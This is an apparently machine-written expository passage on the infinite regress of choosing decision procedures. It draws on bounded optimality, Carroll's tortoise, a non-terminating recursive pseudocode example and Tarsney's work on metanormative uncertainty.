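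V doesn't include the time and effort the designer spends, so she faces the regress herself. She has limited time to look for a good program, and she must decide how to look. Russell and Subramanian made the search easier by loosening the standard. A program meets their standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program on hard enough problems. The designer must still decide how long to search.

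### Where a program's regress ends

A program doesn't need to decide anything to start running. The machine carries out its instructions one after another, and any choice the program makes among methods happens during those steps. So a fixed algorithm seems to end the regress, because at the lowest level the machine runs something the program never had to choose.

Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in 1895. In his story, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is too. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for another premise of the same kind. However many premises Achilles adds, the tortoise still has to infer the conclusion from them at some point. An agent that only added procedures to a list would likewise never use one.

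Having a fixed algorithm isn't enough, though. This one never returns anything:

```
Decide(question):
    method = Decide("Which method should I use for this: " + question)
    return the answer that method gives to question
```

Decide first calls itself with a longer question about which method to use, and that call does the same. The algorithm is fixed and the machine runs it correctly, but the calls continue until memory runs out. To end the regress, the programmer has to add a default, such as "if the question is about which method to use, compare the payoffs". The program can then choose a method for other questions without first choosing a method for choosing methods.

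Any default ends the regress, even a bad one, so ending the regress is no reason to think a procedure is good. For example, the programmer could write "if the question is about which method to use, take the first in the alphabet", and the regress would end just as quickly as with a good default.

The fact that the program had to start with some procedure also doesn't justify the one it started with. It couldn't have chosen its first procedure before it had one, so there is no point in blaming it for the one it got, but that is only an excuse. Someone who learned as a child to make every decision by tossing a coin may have an excuse too, but tossing a coin is still a bad way to choose a surgeon. The program must always be following some procedure. Even if it refuses to act until it has found a justified one, it is following a procedure of waiting, and is worse off for the delay. But it needn't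 keep the procedure it started with, because a program can rewrite its own defaults if its current procedure recommends doing so.

A better reply is that a procedure doesn't need a rational choice behind it. The quick program is the right one for the slower parcel sorter because it earns the most there, and it would still be right if it had got onto the machine by accident. People also rely on abilities they never chose, such as telling which of two piles is larger, and the resulting judgements can be reasonable.

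Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, argues for a limited version of this view about agents who are unsure which principles to follow. He agrees with philosophers who say that the regress commits us to at least one norm that applies to every agent, whatever the agent believes about norms. But he thinks this could be a norm about how to respond to uncertainty, rather than a first-order norm about which acts are right. If there is such a norm, a program's default can be justified because it conforms to the norm, even if the program has no argument for the default.

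A procedure can therefore be justified even if no one chose it, but the agent that follows it may be unable to tell whether it is justified. Suppose the investor stops after two levels by default. With the gains in the table, it makes only $1 less than it would by stopping after three. If the third level added $400 instead of $4, the investor would still stop after two levels and make $118. It could discover its mistake only by going on to the third level, which its default prevents.
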